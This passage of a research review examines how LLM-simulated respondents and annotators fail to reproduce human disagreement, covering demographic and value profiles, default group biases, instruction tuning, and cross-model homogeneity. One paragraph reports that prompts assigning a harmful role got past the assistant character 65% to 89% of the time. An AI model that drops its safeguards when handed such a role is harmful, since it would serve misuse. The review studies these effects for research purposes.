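The average results stay largely the same when the prompt changes. *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* found that models expressed similar values within one language when the prompt was reworded. Eriksson and colleagues tested all four models with three versions of their question, which asked them to predict the average response, to say directly how appropriate the behaviour is, or to rate on a scale from 0 to 100. The estimated differences between societies were too small in all 12 combinations. Abels and colleagues varied the instruction to answer as someone from a given country, from a plain request to a warning against neutral answers, and the error changed only modestly.

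Misreading the direction of the scale is a bigger risk. *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026) examines cases from the European Social Survey in which a model ranked countries backwards, possibly because it misread items whose agreement scale runs in the opposite direction from usual. A model that makes this mistake could seem to have a country's attitudes reversed even if its knowledge of the country is accurate. The paper also tests whether the country name carries specific information by giving the model the wrong one. If it does, labelling a Spaniard's profile as Swedish should make the model's answers match those of real Spaniards less well.

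### Profiles built from values

A country name does not specify what people there believe, so Abels and colleagues used real respondents' answers to ten World Values Survey items that define the two main cultural dimensions. They had a language model turn each answer into a sentence about the person. The sentences also had to prevent inferences that go beyond the answer. For example, someone who opposes homosexuality need not hold conservative views in general, and someone who voted need not follow politics closely. Sentences without this precaution produced larger errors.

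The team tested 12 models on other questions from the survey in ten countries. Nine of the countries, including Moldova, Ghana, Japan and Sweden, are at the extremes of the cultural map, and the tenth is the United Kingdom. They measured the error in each country's average answer. Value profiles gave lower errors than demographic profiles and country names for most combinations of model and country. The improvement was largest in countries such as Ghana, where the other methods did worst.

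Adding the person's nationality reduced the error a lot for demographic profiles, but only modestly for value profiles. The value profiles came from real Ghanaians or Swedes, so they already contained information about the country, and the modest gain doesn't mean that the models knew the countries well. Developers can build such profiles only for populations that someone has surveyed. Some test questions, such as the importance of religion, are also close to the values in the profile, which raises the problem that Suchecki and Florès found with obedience.

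Answers from value profiles were more varied than those from country names, but still much less varied than people's. Raising the temperature would spread the answers out, but on an ordered scale it also pulls the average towards the middle. Abels and colleagues therefore adjust each answer distribution in a way that leaves the average alone:

$$q_k \propto p_k^{1/T}\exp(\beta r_k)$$

Here $p_k$ is the model's probability for option $k$, $r_k$ is that option's position on the scale, and a temperature $T$ above 1 flattens the distribution. The researchers choose $\beta$ to restore the original average. Suppose that for one profile a model puts most of its probability on 2 on a four-point scale, and $T$ is 2.

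| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's own probabilities | 9% | 81% | 9% | 1% | 2.02 |
| After flattening | 19% | 56% | 19% | 6% | 2.13 |
| After restoring the average | 23% | 57% | 16% | 4% | 2.02 |

The variance rises to about 2.6 times its original value. The team chose the temperature for each question by fitting it to human answers on the other questions. The adjusted distributions matched the variety of human answers much more closely.

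For preference data, the method has two serious limits. It doesn't change any profile's average answer, so the variety it adds is noise within each profile and doesn't move the profiles' averages further apart. It also has no effect when there are only two options, because the average then fixes the probability of each option, and restoring the average undoes the flattening. A simulated judge who picks answer A 95% of the time would still pick it 95% of the time.

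### Changing one attribute at a time

A country can have the right average while the model misjudges the differences within it. Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Align*, measured this by changing one attribute of a profile, such as rural to urban residence, and keeping the country, question and other attributes fixed. For each answer, they calculated

$$\text{effect} = P(\text{answer} \mid \text{urban}) - P(\text{answer} \mid \text{rural})$$

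once for the model and once for matching survey respondents. They call the result stereotyping if the model's effect is larger than the real one, erasure if it is smaller, and flipped if it goes in the opposite direction. Suppose city dwellers in a country are 15 points more likely than villagers to approve of divorce. A model that makes them 50 points more likely is stereotyping, and one that gives both the same answer is guilty of erasure.

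The demographic attribute that most affects people's values differs between countries. In the survey data, gender had the largest effect on economic values in Australia, while in India urban or rural residence did. For views on migration, education mattered most in Australia and urban or rural residence in India. A model that applied one country's pattern everywhere would make different mistakes in each place.

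The survey effects are uncertain for narrow groups, because Luo and colleagues accepted groups with as few as ten respondents. With ten people on each side of a comparison and opinion evenly divided, the difference between the two shares has a standard error of about 22 percentage points, so chance alone could easily make an effect appear reversed.

Luo and colleagues scored how closely a model's distribution of answers matched the human one in 14 countries, on a scale from 0 to 100. Without extra training, Llama-3.1-8B scored about 3.4 points lower on the World Values Survey for poorer and emerging countries than for rich industrial ones. After the team trained it to reproduce the effects of single attributes and each group's most common answer, the gap fell to 1.1 points. On a separate international survey not used in training, it fell from 2.5 to 0.9. The remaining gap is small, but the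 score compares groups, so it doesn't measure whether two simulated Indians with the same four attributes would disagree as often as two real ones.

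## Does naming a minority group bring the model closer to that group's judgments?

People within one country disagree too, and developers often try to represent this disagreement by naming a race, gender or age group in the profile. To tell whether this helps, we first need to know whose judgments the model reproduces when the prompt names no group.

### Whose judgments does the default resemble?

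*Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) made the first large comparison, using OpinionQA, a dataset the team built from 1,498 Pew Research Center questions. The paper scored how closely nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs matched the answers of 60 American groups, with 1 for a perfect match. When the prompt included no profile, the base models were closest to people with low incomes and moderate politics, while OpenAI's instruction-tuned models were closest to liberal, well-educated and well-paid people.

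OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.801 for closeness to the opinions of people earning under $30,000 and 0.777 for people earning $100,000 or more. For text-davinci-003, a later model trained on human feedback, the scores were 0.692 and 0.708. The later model was closer to the higher earners than to the lower earners, but much further from both groups than davinci was. It typically gave one option a probability above 99%, while people in the real groups chose different answers. Its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates and left out the views of those who disagreed.

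In *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?*, Schäfer, Combs and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on ratings of offensive Reddit comments and polite emails. On a five-point scale, the models' offensiveness ratings were about 0.2 points further from those of Black raters than from those of White raters. For politeness, the difference was about 0.15. The gap between the models' offensiveness ratings and people's also grew by about 0.01 points for each year of a rater's age. Between a rater of 25 and one of 65, that is a difference of roughly 0.4 points, more than the racial difference.

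Both models' politeness ratings were also further from those of people without a high school diploma, by 0.34 to 0.57 points, but that group gave only 76 ratings. Overall, demographics explained little of the distance between models and people.

Occhipinti and colleagues made the most detailed comparison. They tested 23 open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters, including 11 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. The models rated 7,210 texts for intimacy, offensiveness or politeness, and 971 people had given 43,402 ratings of the same texts. For each text, the researchers used the similarity score based on the earth mover's distance to compare the model's probabilities for the five ratings with each group's distribution of ratings.

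Without a profile, base models' similarity scores were on average 0.089 higher for White raters than for Black raters, and instruction-tuned models' scores were 0.047 higher. A similarity difference of 0.25 corresponds to one step on the rating scale, so these gaps are about 0.36 and 0.19 steps. The gap for instruction-tuned models is close to what Schäfer and colleagues found for GPT-4o and Claude.

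### How much of the gap comes from counting raters?

The size of these gaps is unreliable, because each text had only about six ratings and many had a single Black or Asian rater. Suppose a model gives each of the five possible ratings a probability of 20%, and this exactly matches the true views of two groups. If four people from the first group and one from the second rate a text, the model's similarity averages 0.81 to the first group's ratings and 0.60 to the second's. This gap of 0.21 comes entirely from the difference in the number of raters.

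When Occhipinti and colleagues kept only one random rating per group for each text, the base models' gaps shrank substantially and a few reversed. The instruction-tuned models' racial gaps also shrank, but all of these models were still closer to White raters than to Black raters, so the direction of their racial gaps is more certain than the size.

Other leanings were less consistent. When the three tasks were pooled, every model was closest to college-educated raters, but on offensiveness, nine of the 12 instruction-tuned models were closest to raters with a high school education or less. Base models generally matched the oldest raters best, while most instruction-tuned models best matched the youngest. No model was clearly closer to men or to women. The study dropped non-binary and Hispanic raters because there were too few of them, so it can't show how well the models match those groups.

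### A study that found no consistent favourite

Brown, Atreja and colleagues (2025) reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Evaluating how LLM annotations represent diverse views on contentious topics*. GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Gemini 1.5 Flash labelled texts from four datasets, using three prompts without a profile. The models agreed more with White raters on offensiveness and politeness, but more with non-White raters on a set of toxic comments. The estimated probability of agreeing with any group was between 0.46 and 0.55. Disagreement among a text's raters was by far the best predictor of whether a model agreed with a given rater.

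That last result is partly arithmetic, because a model can match at most half of the raters when they split evenly between two labels. Disagreement can therefore be the strongest predictor even if the model fails to match the same group each time. However, Brown and colleagues found that leaving disagreement out of the analysis barely changed the demographic results, so including it had not hidden large differences between groups.

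Their method could still miss some differences. It combined Black and Asian raters into one non-White group, although half of Occhipinti and colleagues' instruction-tuned models were closer to Asian raters on politeness than to any other racial group. It also counted a rating one step away from a person's as no better than one four steps away.

The three studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. All of them used POPQUORN, a collection of offensiveness and politeness ratings, and found models somewhat closer to White raters on it. Because they share this data, they don't confirm one another independently. The result on toxic comments gives reason to doubt that models lean this way on every collection of texts. None of the datasets contains choices between two chatbot answers.

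### What happens when the prompt names the group

Occhipinti and colleagues measured how much a group's own profile raised or lowered the model's similarity to that group.

Profiles improved 10 of the 11 base models, by 0.014 on average. Among the 12 instruction-tuned models, they helped five, hurt five and left two unchanged. The average effect was close to zero because the gains and losses roughly cancelled out, so it does not mean profiles are harmless.

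The average combines gains for some groups with losses for others. With instruction-tuned models, profiles improved the match with White raters, men, and people with a high school education or a college degree, but worsened it for Asian raters, women, people with graduate degrees and, most of all, Black raters. The loss for Black raters was 0.033 (95% interval 0.020 to 0.048), about 70% as large as the gap between White and Black raters that a developer might have hoped to close.

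Naming two attributes gave a similar result. White men gained 0.009, Black men lost 0.019 and Black women lost 0.036. The losses do not depend simply on a group's size, since the groups in this study include women, who are not a minority.

Naming a minority group worsened the match mostly on the offensiveness task. On politeness, no minority profile made the match worse, and on intimacy only the Black profile did so reliably, by 0.018. The table shows the offensiveness results for instruction-tuned models. The first two columns put ratings on a scale from 0 to 1, so one step equals 0.25.

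| Profile | Group's real difference from the average rater | Change in the model's rating | Change in similarity to the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | +0.052 | +0.080 | −0.074 |
| Asian | −0.003 | +0.010 | −0.035 |
| Woman | +0.003 | +0.039 | −0.035 |
| Black woman | +0.061 | +0.104 | −0.087 |

Black raters found the comments more offensive than other people did, and the Black profile raised the models' ratings, but by about 50% too much. That overshoot of 0.028 can't by itself explain a loss of 0.074. The models' starting point probably explains most of it. On this task, upward shifts took instruction-tuned models away from the human ratings, which suggests that their default was already at or above the level of Black raters. If so, almost the whole shift was in the wrong direction. The same explanation fits the figures for women, whose real ratings were no different from average, but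 not those for Asian raters, where the loss is much larger than the average shift.

Larger instruction-tuned models matched people better overall, but the effect of a profile had almost no correlation across all 23 models with the number of parameters.

### Base models compared with instruction-tuned ones

For base models, profiles improved the match with every group. The models' spread-out predictions don't fully explain this, because the average gain rose from 0.014 to 0.032 when Occhipinti and colleagues compared only the model's most likely rating with the group's most common one.

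However, a gain in agreement with a group doesn't prove that the model has learned how that group differs from others. On politeness, the models' ratings without a profile averaged 0.38 on the 0-to-1 scale, while people's averaged 0.58. Almost any profile raised the models' ratings, and larger rises brought larger gains in agreement. But only five of 11 profiles moved the ratings in the direction the group differed from average.

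A stricter test compares two profiles with each other. Both start from the same default, so subtracting one shift from the other removes any correction that applies to everyone. The table shows these differences, calculated from the published averages.

| Task and comparison | Real raters | Base models | Instruction-tuned models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness, Black minus White | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
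| Offensiveness, women minus men | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Politeness, Black minus White | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness, women minus men | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy, Black minus White | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
| Intimacy, women minus men | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

Neither base nor instruction-tuned models consistently matched the racial differences in people's ratings. Base models reproduced the difference in offensiveness ratings almost exactly, while instruction-tuned models exaggerated it by half. Instruction-tuned models came closer than base models on intimacy, and both kinds of model reversed the difference on politeness.

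The evidence against instruction tuning comes from the 11 matched pairs, in which both models have the same family and size. But the instruction-tuned models received prompts in a chat template, while the base models received plain text. The two versions also started from different defaults, which affects whether a shift up or down counts as an improvement.

The wording of the profile also matters. In the main test, the prompt described the annotator to the model. In a second version, the annotator stated the same facts in the first person, as in an interview. With instruction-tuned models, the interview profiles made the match worse for all 16 groups, including White raters and men. The gains for majority groups therefore appeared only in the main test, while the losses for Black raters appeared in both versions.

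### A profile that does nothing and a profile that misleads

Suppose that Black raters give a set of comments an average of 3.2 and White raters an average of 2.9, while the model's default is 3.5. If the profiles have no effect, both simulated groups average 3.5, so the difference between them disappears and the simulated Black average is 0.3 too high.

Now suppose that the Black profile raises the rating to 3.8 and the White profile leaves it at 3.5. The simulated groups differ by 0.3, as the real ones do. But the rating from the Black profile is 0.6 higher than the real group's, twice the error without a profile. A developer who measured only disagreement between profiles would count this as a success.

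When a profile names a minority group, the model can still fall back on its default judgments, or it can misjudge the group's views. The second fault can restore disagreement or even produce too much of it. The similarity score alone can't always distinguish the two faults because it doesn't show whether the model's ratings are above or below the group's. Researchers therefore also need to report how far and in which direction the profile moved the ratings.

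In *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates*, Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues distinguish simulated answers that fail to capture what a study is about from answers that systematically misrepresent certain groups. The second problem is easy to miss in a panel's average. If a group makes up 10% of a panel and its simulated members rate everything 0.3 points too high, the average rises by only 0.03 points.

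A change in a model's ratings is also weak evidence, on its own, that the model has responded to the group. Schäfer and colleagues compared demographic profiles with irrelevant ones that gave a height, a star sign, a house number and a favourite colour. The demographic profiles moved the ratings by 0.16 to 0.25 points on average. The irrelevant profiles also caused substantial changes, some larger than the demographic ones. Schäfer and colleagues still consider the demographic changes more systematic, because they varied with attributes such as age, while the irrelevant changes followed no pattern. They ran each prompt only once, so some of both kinds of change could be noise, and they didn't test whether the demographic profiles brought the ratings closer to those of the people described.

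In the older OpinionQA study, naming a group did move most models somewhat closer to that group's answers. Santurkar and colleagues tested the models on 500 contentious questions, describing each of 22 groups in three ways. The improvement was usually similar for every group, so the groups that the default had matched worst were still matched less well than the others. This overstates the improvement, because for each question the researchers kept whichever description had worked best, which required knowing the human answers.

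### Do simulated members of a group sound like outsiders?

Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, argue that a model may reflect a group's reputation better than its views because of the text it was trained on. Most text on the web doesn't record who wrote it, and when a passage does mention an identity, the writer may be an outsider describing the group. A prompt that names the identity may therefore bring out what others say about the group's members.

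Wang and colleagues tested this with 3,200 American participants and 16 identities defined by race, gender, age or disability. Some participants answered as themselves, and others imitated a group they did not belong to. Four 2023 models, including GPT-4, answered the same open questions in the role of each identity. The researchers used six measures to test whether the models' answers were closer to those of real members or to the imitations.

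One question asked what it is like to have a given identity in American society. Six measures and four models gave 24 comparisons per identity. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On political questions, the result for White people mostly disappeared, while the results for the other two groups remained and similar ones appeared for women and Generation Z. In one answer about immigration, GPT-4, playing a person with impaired vision, mentioned being unable to fully see the crowds at the border.

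The effect didn't appear when people and models explained whether a message was toxic, the task closest to judging chatbot answers. Profiles made little difference to people or models on that task. This doesn't contradict the losses on offensiveness that Occhipinti and colleagues found, because the tests use different baselines. A profile can move a model away from a group's ratings without bringing it closer to outsiders' imitations of that group. The toxicity test also used only three messages.

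When Wang and colleagues replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, the answers often moved closer to those of real Black participants but did not fully match them. Llama-2 was an exception for Black men. Names of White people did not consistently improve the answers. The idea behind using names is that writers' names appear beside their text more often than their race does.

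All four models also gave less varied answers than real members of a group did on nearly every measure. In 100 answers to a question, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of five possible positions. Simulated non-binary people often wrote about others ignoring their pronouns, while real participants also described using more than one set of pronouns and disputes over who counts as non-binary. Raising GPT-4's temperature made its answers incoherent before they became as varied as those of real participants.

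The count of positions is less reliable than the other measures because participants classified their own answers, while GPT-3.5 classified the models' answers and may have missed small differences. But measures based directly on the text also showed less variety in the models' answers than in the human ones, although some of the human variety probably comes from differences in writing style.

Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to the way training rewards likely text. This part of the argument is weaker than the evidence for the flattening itself. Suppose 70% of a group would write answer A and 30% answer B. If a model gives A a probability of $q$, its average loss in training is

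$$-0.7\log q - 0.3\log(1-q)$$

This loss is lowest at $q = 0.7$ and grows without limit as $q$ approaches 1, so training penalises a model that always gives the majority answer and favours one that reproduces the split. The four models tested had all gone through further training after this stage, so the experiment can't show which stage removed the variety. The base models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested spread their probability almost evenly over the five ratings, with an average normalised entropy of 0.92, compared with 0.27 for the instruction-tuned models. Part of the base models' spread could be uncertainty about the task, but we would expect low entropy if learning to predict text were enough to remove the variety in a group's answers.

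## Why do different profiles lead to the same answer?

Researchers have proposed five main causes, which may act together. They have tested some by changing the suspected cause and measuring the effect, but the evidence for others is only correlational. Instruction tuning is the most obvious candidate, because the base models that Occhipinti and colleagues tested spread their probability over the possible answers far more evenly than the instruction-tuned models did.

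### Instruction tuning

Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025), in *SimBench*, combined 20 datasets of multiple-choice questions, on subjects from political opinions to moral dilemmas and jokes. They had 45 models predict how a described group, such as American crowdworkers, had divided its answers. They then compared each prediction with an even guess:

$$S_i = 100\left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{TVD}(P_i, Q_i)}{\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{j \in D}\mathrm{TVD}(P_j, U_j)}\right)$$

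$P_i$ is the real split on question $i$, $Q_i$ is the predicted split, $U_j$ is an even split and $D$ is the dataset. The total variation distance (TVD) is the share of votes that must move to turn one split into the other. A perfect prediction scores 100, and predicting an even split on every question averages 0. The best model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8.

The models included 13 pairs of a base model and its instruction-tuned version. On questions where people mostly agreed, tuning raised the score by up to 40 points. The gain shrank as people's answers varied more and disappeared at a normalised entropy of about 0.8, which for two options is a split of roughly 76 to 24. On more divided questions, the base models did better. The correlation between human entropy and the gain was −0.94, but it was calculated from averages over many questions, so single questions follow the trend much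 less closely.

A base model could do well on divisive questions without knowing anything about people, by guessing an even split. Suppose the real split in a dataset of yes-or-no questions averages 25 points from even. An even guess then scores 100 on a question that splits people 50 to 50 and −80 on one that splits them 95 to 5. The base version of Llama-3.1-70B averaged 1.2, barely better than an even guess, so part of the base models' advantage may come from uncertainty.

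Hu and colleagues attribute the narrowing to the training objective. Pretraining favours a model that reproduces the spread of human views. Preference training favours high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving far from the model's earlier behaviour, and its ideal result is

$$q(y) \propto p_0(y)\exp\big(r(y)/\beta\big)$$

where $p_0(y)$ is the earlier probability of answer $y$, $r(y)$ is its reward and $\beta$ is the weight of the penalty. Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, which gives a reward gap of about 0.85, and that the earlier model wrote both equally often. With $\beta = 1$, the trained model writes A 70% of the time, exactly the raters' split. With $\beta = 0.1$, it writes A 99.98% of the time. Preference training therefore doesn't have to erase minority tastes, but with a weak penalty it nearly does. The formula describes the answers a chatbot writes,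 and it is an assumption that the same narrowing affects its choices when it judges answers as someone else.

Scores for OLMo-2, a model family that its developer released at successive stages of training, don't fit this explanation neatly.

| OLMo-2 size | Base model | After supervised training | After preference training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 2.6 | −11.4 | −19.6 |
| 13 billion | 13.8 | −20.5 | 9.4 |
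| 32 billion | 15.9 | 11.3 | 19.8 |

At all three sizes, the score fell after supervised training on example conversations, although that stage uses the same kind of objective as pretraining. Preference training then raised it for the two larger models. But the first two columns also differ in how the team read the answers. It took base models' predictions from the probabilities of the option letters and had tuned models state percentages, because tuned models did substantially better that way. The scores are also averages, which give little information about variety on their own.

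The change in method also weakens another analysis by Hu and colleagues, who estimated how much of tuning's effect comes from reduced entropy. They found that the lower entropy of the models' predictions lowered the score by 1.74 points, while all the other effects of tuning raised it by 6.46, a net gain of 4.72. They call this a causal analysis, but it consists of two regressions. It is valid only if nothing else affected both entropy and score, and the switch from letter probabilities to stated percentages could have affected both.

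Centaur provides better evidence that the kind of training matters. It is Llama-3.1-70B further trained on people's recorded choices in psychology experiments. Centaur scored 8.5, compared with 1.2 for the base model and 16.6 for the instruction-tuned version. According to Hu and colleagues, it also kept the base model's strength on divisive questions, so further training doesn't always narrow the answers.

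Instruction tuning also narrows what simulated users write in conversation. In *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026), seven pairs of base and instruction-tuned models wrote a user's next message in dialogues from five collections. The tuned models gave their own messages a much higher probability than those written by real people, while the base models gave both about the same probability. Only the tuned models were told to simulate a user. Neither kind received a profile, so the result concerns the range of language and not disagreement between profiles.

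### The assistant character

Instruction tuning also gives a model a default character, the helpful assistant, which may persist when the model plays another role. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this character inside three open-weight models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They had each model answer 240 questions in 275 roles, from lawyer to ghost, and recorded its activations, the numbers it computes internally as it writes. They then averaged the activations for each role into a single point.

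The direction along which the roles differed most was nearly the same in all three models. Bards, ghosts and tricksters were at one end. Consultants, reviewers and evaluators were at the other, along with the model answering as itself, which was almost at the extreme. Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the model's average activations as itself and its average activations in the roles it fully adopted.

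They then moved the activations along the axis while the models played 50 roles close to the assistant, such as lawyer or debugger. Without this steering, the models typically took on the role but still identified as an AI. Qwen, playing an economist, said that Alibaba had developed it. When steered away from the assistant, it said it was born in São Paulo. Stronger steering made Llama and Gemma write mystical, theatrical prose.

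These results suggest why simulated judges might return to the default. Evaluators and reviewers are among the roles closest to the assistant, and requests for bounded tasks kept the models in their assistant character, while emotional or introspective conversations moved them away from it. Choosing between two answers is a bounded task. But Lu and colleagues measured identity and harmful behaviour and did not have several profiles judge the same answers, so a simulated retiree who claims to be human may still choose what the assistant would choose.

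The assistant character also seems easy to displace. Prompts that assigned a harmful role succeeded 65% to 89% of the time, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a role. Lu and colleagues conclude that training "only loosely tethers" models to the assistant. The character may not come entirely from instruction tuning. Two base models steered towards the assistant more often described themselves as therapists, consultants and other helpful people. The experiments did not include frontier models or use reasoning.

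*Investigating Assistant Bias in LLM User Simulators Using a Role Vector* (2026) reports an experiment in which a model played a struggling student in a maths-tutoring test while its activations were steered towards the role of a user. The stronger the steering, the more the conversations resembled those of real students. Steering may not affect variety, though, because every simulated student could become more lifelike in the same way.

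### Unused parts of the profile

Simulated users can depart from the model's default answers and still agree with each other if the model uses only a few items from each profile. If it used only sex and three levels of political leaning, 1,000 detailed profiles would produce at most six different sets of answers, apart from noise.

Xiao and colleagues attribute the clustering in their populations to this kind of loss. When their simulated people introduced themselves, they mentioned between 38% and 69% of five basic attributes, depending on the model. This is weak evidence, because real people rarely mention their social class in introductions either.

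Fröhling and colleagues review several studies that varied the profile's contents. Giorgi and others (2024) found that political ideology seemed to influence simulated answers most and gender least. Hwang and others (2023) found that a person's three most relevant past opinions worked about as well as demographics, ideology and 16 random opinions together. This result doesn't show whether the model ignored the extra details or whether they had no bearing on the question.

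Luz de Araujo and others (2025) found that irrelevant details, such as a name or a favourite colour, reduced accuracy on tasks with right answers by up to 30 percentage points. Models therefore don't reliably ignore unimportant details, and they may be weighting the details in a profile poorly rather than neglecting them.

The most direct interventions show that a profile's contents can change the answers. Suchecki and Florès removed influential items, and *Probe What-If Worlds Before You Ship* removed whole profiles. It remains uncertain whether an attribute still matters when many others surround it. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* (2026) edits one attribute at a time to test whether effects measured in isolation also predict behaviour within richer profiles.

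### Shared tastes across makers

Running the profiles on several models won't be enough to restore disagreement if models from different companies prefer the same things. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended prompts from real conversations, such as a request for a metaphor about time, and collected 50 answers per prompt from each model. The team converted the answers into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measured how similar the lists were, with 1 as the highest possible score. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair. Asked for a motto for a page about success and wealth, two Qwen models wrote the same sentence.

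These figures are hard to interpret without a good baseline. Jiang and colleagues report a similarity of 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated prompts, but only as a guide to the scale. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) measured pairs of answers that responded to the same prompt with different ideas, such as time as a river and time as a thief. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, close to the bottom of the range for answers from different models. Some convergence remained, since pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often as pairs with different ideas.

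Neither study has a human baseline. Schaeffer and colleagues found the river metaphor in 80.5% of answers from 15 newer models, but people have compared time to a river since antiquity and might do so as often as the models do. Schaeffer's team tried to collect human answers but gave up because they suspected that a language model had written most of them.

Jiang and colleagues also collected 31,250 human judgments, with 25 people judging each item. These included 18,750 quality ratings of single answers and 12,500 choices between two answers to the same prompt. People often disagreed about which answer was better. The researchers also scored answers with 56 language models, six reward models and four model judges. These scores correlated substantially less with average human ratings when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them.

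Some of that drop would occur with any judge. If several answers are about equally good, their average ratings differ mostly by chance. With 25 raters and a standard deviation of one point, the average has a standard error of 0.2 points, which can easily exceed the true difference between two answers. A second group of 25 people would also match the first group's averages less well on these items, so a better measure of the models' failure would be how much worse they match those averages than the second group does.

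The correlations compare models with people, so they don't show whether the models shared the same tastes. The correlated errors of the three frontier judges that Hossain and colleagues tested are more direct evidence on that question. Jiang and colleagues don't settle why the models are similar, but they mention shared data and training on other models' output as possible reasons. Nobody has tested these explanations by training otherwise identical models with and without the suspected data.

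Similarity between models, even if real, can't explain why 500 profiles agree when they all run on one model. It would explain why switching models changes little, and why the answers in a preference pair are often so alike that users have little to disagree about. Jiang and colleagues had 25 people judge 500 pairs, and those judgments could serve as a human reference for testing simulated users on such answers.

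### Recording only the likelier choice

Sometimes the profiles do change the model's probabilities, but the labelling procedure hides the differences. Suppose five profiles choose answer A over answer B with probabilities 0.55, 0.60, 0.70, 0.80 and 0.85. If a developer records each profile's likelier choice, all five labels are A and the profiles appear to agree completely.

If the developer instead samples one choice from each profile, two profiles picked at random disagree about 43% of the time. Most of this disagreement is noise. The table shows the averages over all ten pairs of profiles after the noise correction.

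| What the developer records | Total disagreement | Noise | Real differences between profiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likelier choice | 0% | 0 points | 0 points |
| One sampled choice, temperature 0.5 | 31.9% | 26.8 points | 5.1 points |
| One sampled choice, temperature 1 | 42.7% | 39.4 points | 3.3 points |

A temperature of 0.5 squares the odds of each choice. In this example, that pushes all the probabilities towards 1 but also moves the profiles slightly further apart, before they merge at temperature 0. A developer who compares two simulations run at different temperatures could therefore mistake a difference in settings for a difference in the simulated people.

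Hard labels, which record only each profile's likelier choice, can also exaggerate differences. If one profile chooses A with probability 0.45 and another with probability 0.55, their labels differ even though the probabilities are only ten percentage points apart. The same procedure can therefore produce complete agreement on one preference pair and two opposing camps on another.

Hard labels don't explain all of the missing disagreement, however. In the example, keeping the exact probabilities would recover a difference of only about three points, because the model gave the profiles similar preferences to begin with.

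### What experiments have and haven't tested

| Proposed cause | What researchers have changed | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction tuning | The training, but usually along with the prompt or the way of reading answers | Base and tuned versions show equal real disagreement with the same profiles and format |
| Assistant character | The activations, measuring role-play and realism | Steering away from the assistant leaves real disagreement unchanged |
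| Unused attributes | Items in the profile, mostly in surveys and labelling tasks | Many attributes affect the choices, but the profiles still agree |
| Shared tastes | Nothing, so the evidence is correlational | A panel of models from different makers disagrees as much as people do |
| Hard labels | The temperature and the answer format | The underlying probabilities are as uniform as the labels |

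Comparing instruction-tuned models with their base versions would help most, because it could separate the effects of instruction tuning from those of text prediction. Both versions would get the same profiles and judge the same preference pairs. Xiao and colleagues couldn't do this because all of their models were already instruction-tuned.

Base models follow profiles poorly. They continue text, so after a description and a question they may write another question or switch to a different speaker. Kang and colleagues favour base models for simulating people but acknowledge that the models sometimes drift off topic and lose track of a person's intentions in long conversations. They also argue that samples of a person's own speech suit base models better than a list of traits. If a base model and its fine-tuned version each receive the kind of prompt that suits them, the comparison varies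 the prompt as well as the training.

A base model that answers at random regardless of profile can also look more varied than a tuned model that follows its profiles, so the comparison has to use the differences that remain after the noise correction.

Checkpoints from successive training stages could help fill the gap between the two versions, since a model that has finished supervised training accepts instructions but has not yet gone through preference training. *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?* cites a 2026 study by Kumar and others that traces the diversity of simulated advice-givers through the training stages of OLMo-3. Applying the same design to preference pairs, with one prompt format for every stage after the base model, would show whether disagreement between profiles disappears during supervised training or during preference training.

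## Do longer or better-grounded profiles restore disagreement?

If simulated users agree too often because their profiles leave out most of what makes people different, fuller profiles should help. Researchers have tried longer profiles and profiles built from material from real people's lives. Either change can improve accuracy without restoring disagreement, so the spread of answers matters as much as accuracy.

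### Life stories written by a model

In *Virtual Personas for Language Models via an Anthology of Backstories*, Moon, Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) replaced lists of traits with first-person life stories. They prompted a language model with "Tell me about yourself" and collected about 10,000 answers. In one, a narrator in their sixties remembers going to school hungry.

A story may not reveal its narrator's age or income, so the team had a model answer demographic questions several times as each narrator. They then matched stories to real respondents from three Pew surveys, scoring each match by the probability that the narrator would give the same demographic answers as the respondent. If a narrator gives the respondent's age group 80% of the time, income 50% of the time and region 90% of the time, the score is 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.36.

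Two base models then answered six to eight questions from each survey, using the matched story and the respondent's demographic details. The table shows the average earth mover's distance between the models' answers and the real ones. The last column gives the distance between two random halves of the real sample.

| Survey topic | Llama-3-70B, short biography | Llama-3-70B, story | Mixtral-8x22B, short biography | Mixtral-8x22B, story | Real people |
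|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical and food issues | 0.254 | 0.227 | 0.260 | 0.247 | 0.057 |
| Politics | 0.348 | 0.313 | 0.359 | 0.392 | 0.091 |
| AI and human enhancement | 0.296 | 0.288 | 0.237 | 0.320 | 0.081 |

With Llama, the stories beat the short biographies on all three surveys but closed only 4% to 14% of the gap to the real people. With Mixtral, the stories did worse than the biographies on two surveys. Mixtral's best results on the first and third surveys came from stories that a model had written to fit the respondent's demographics from the start.

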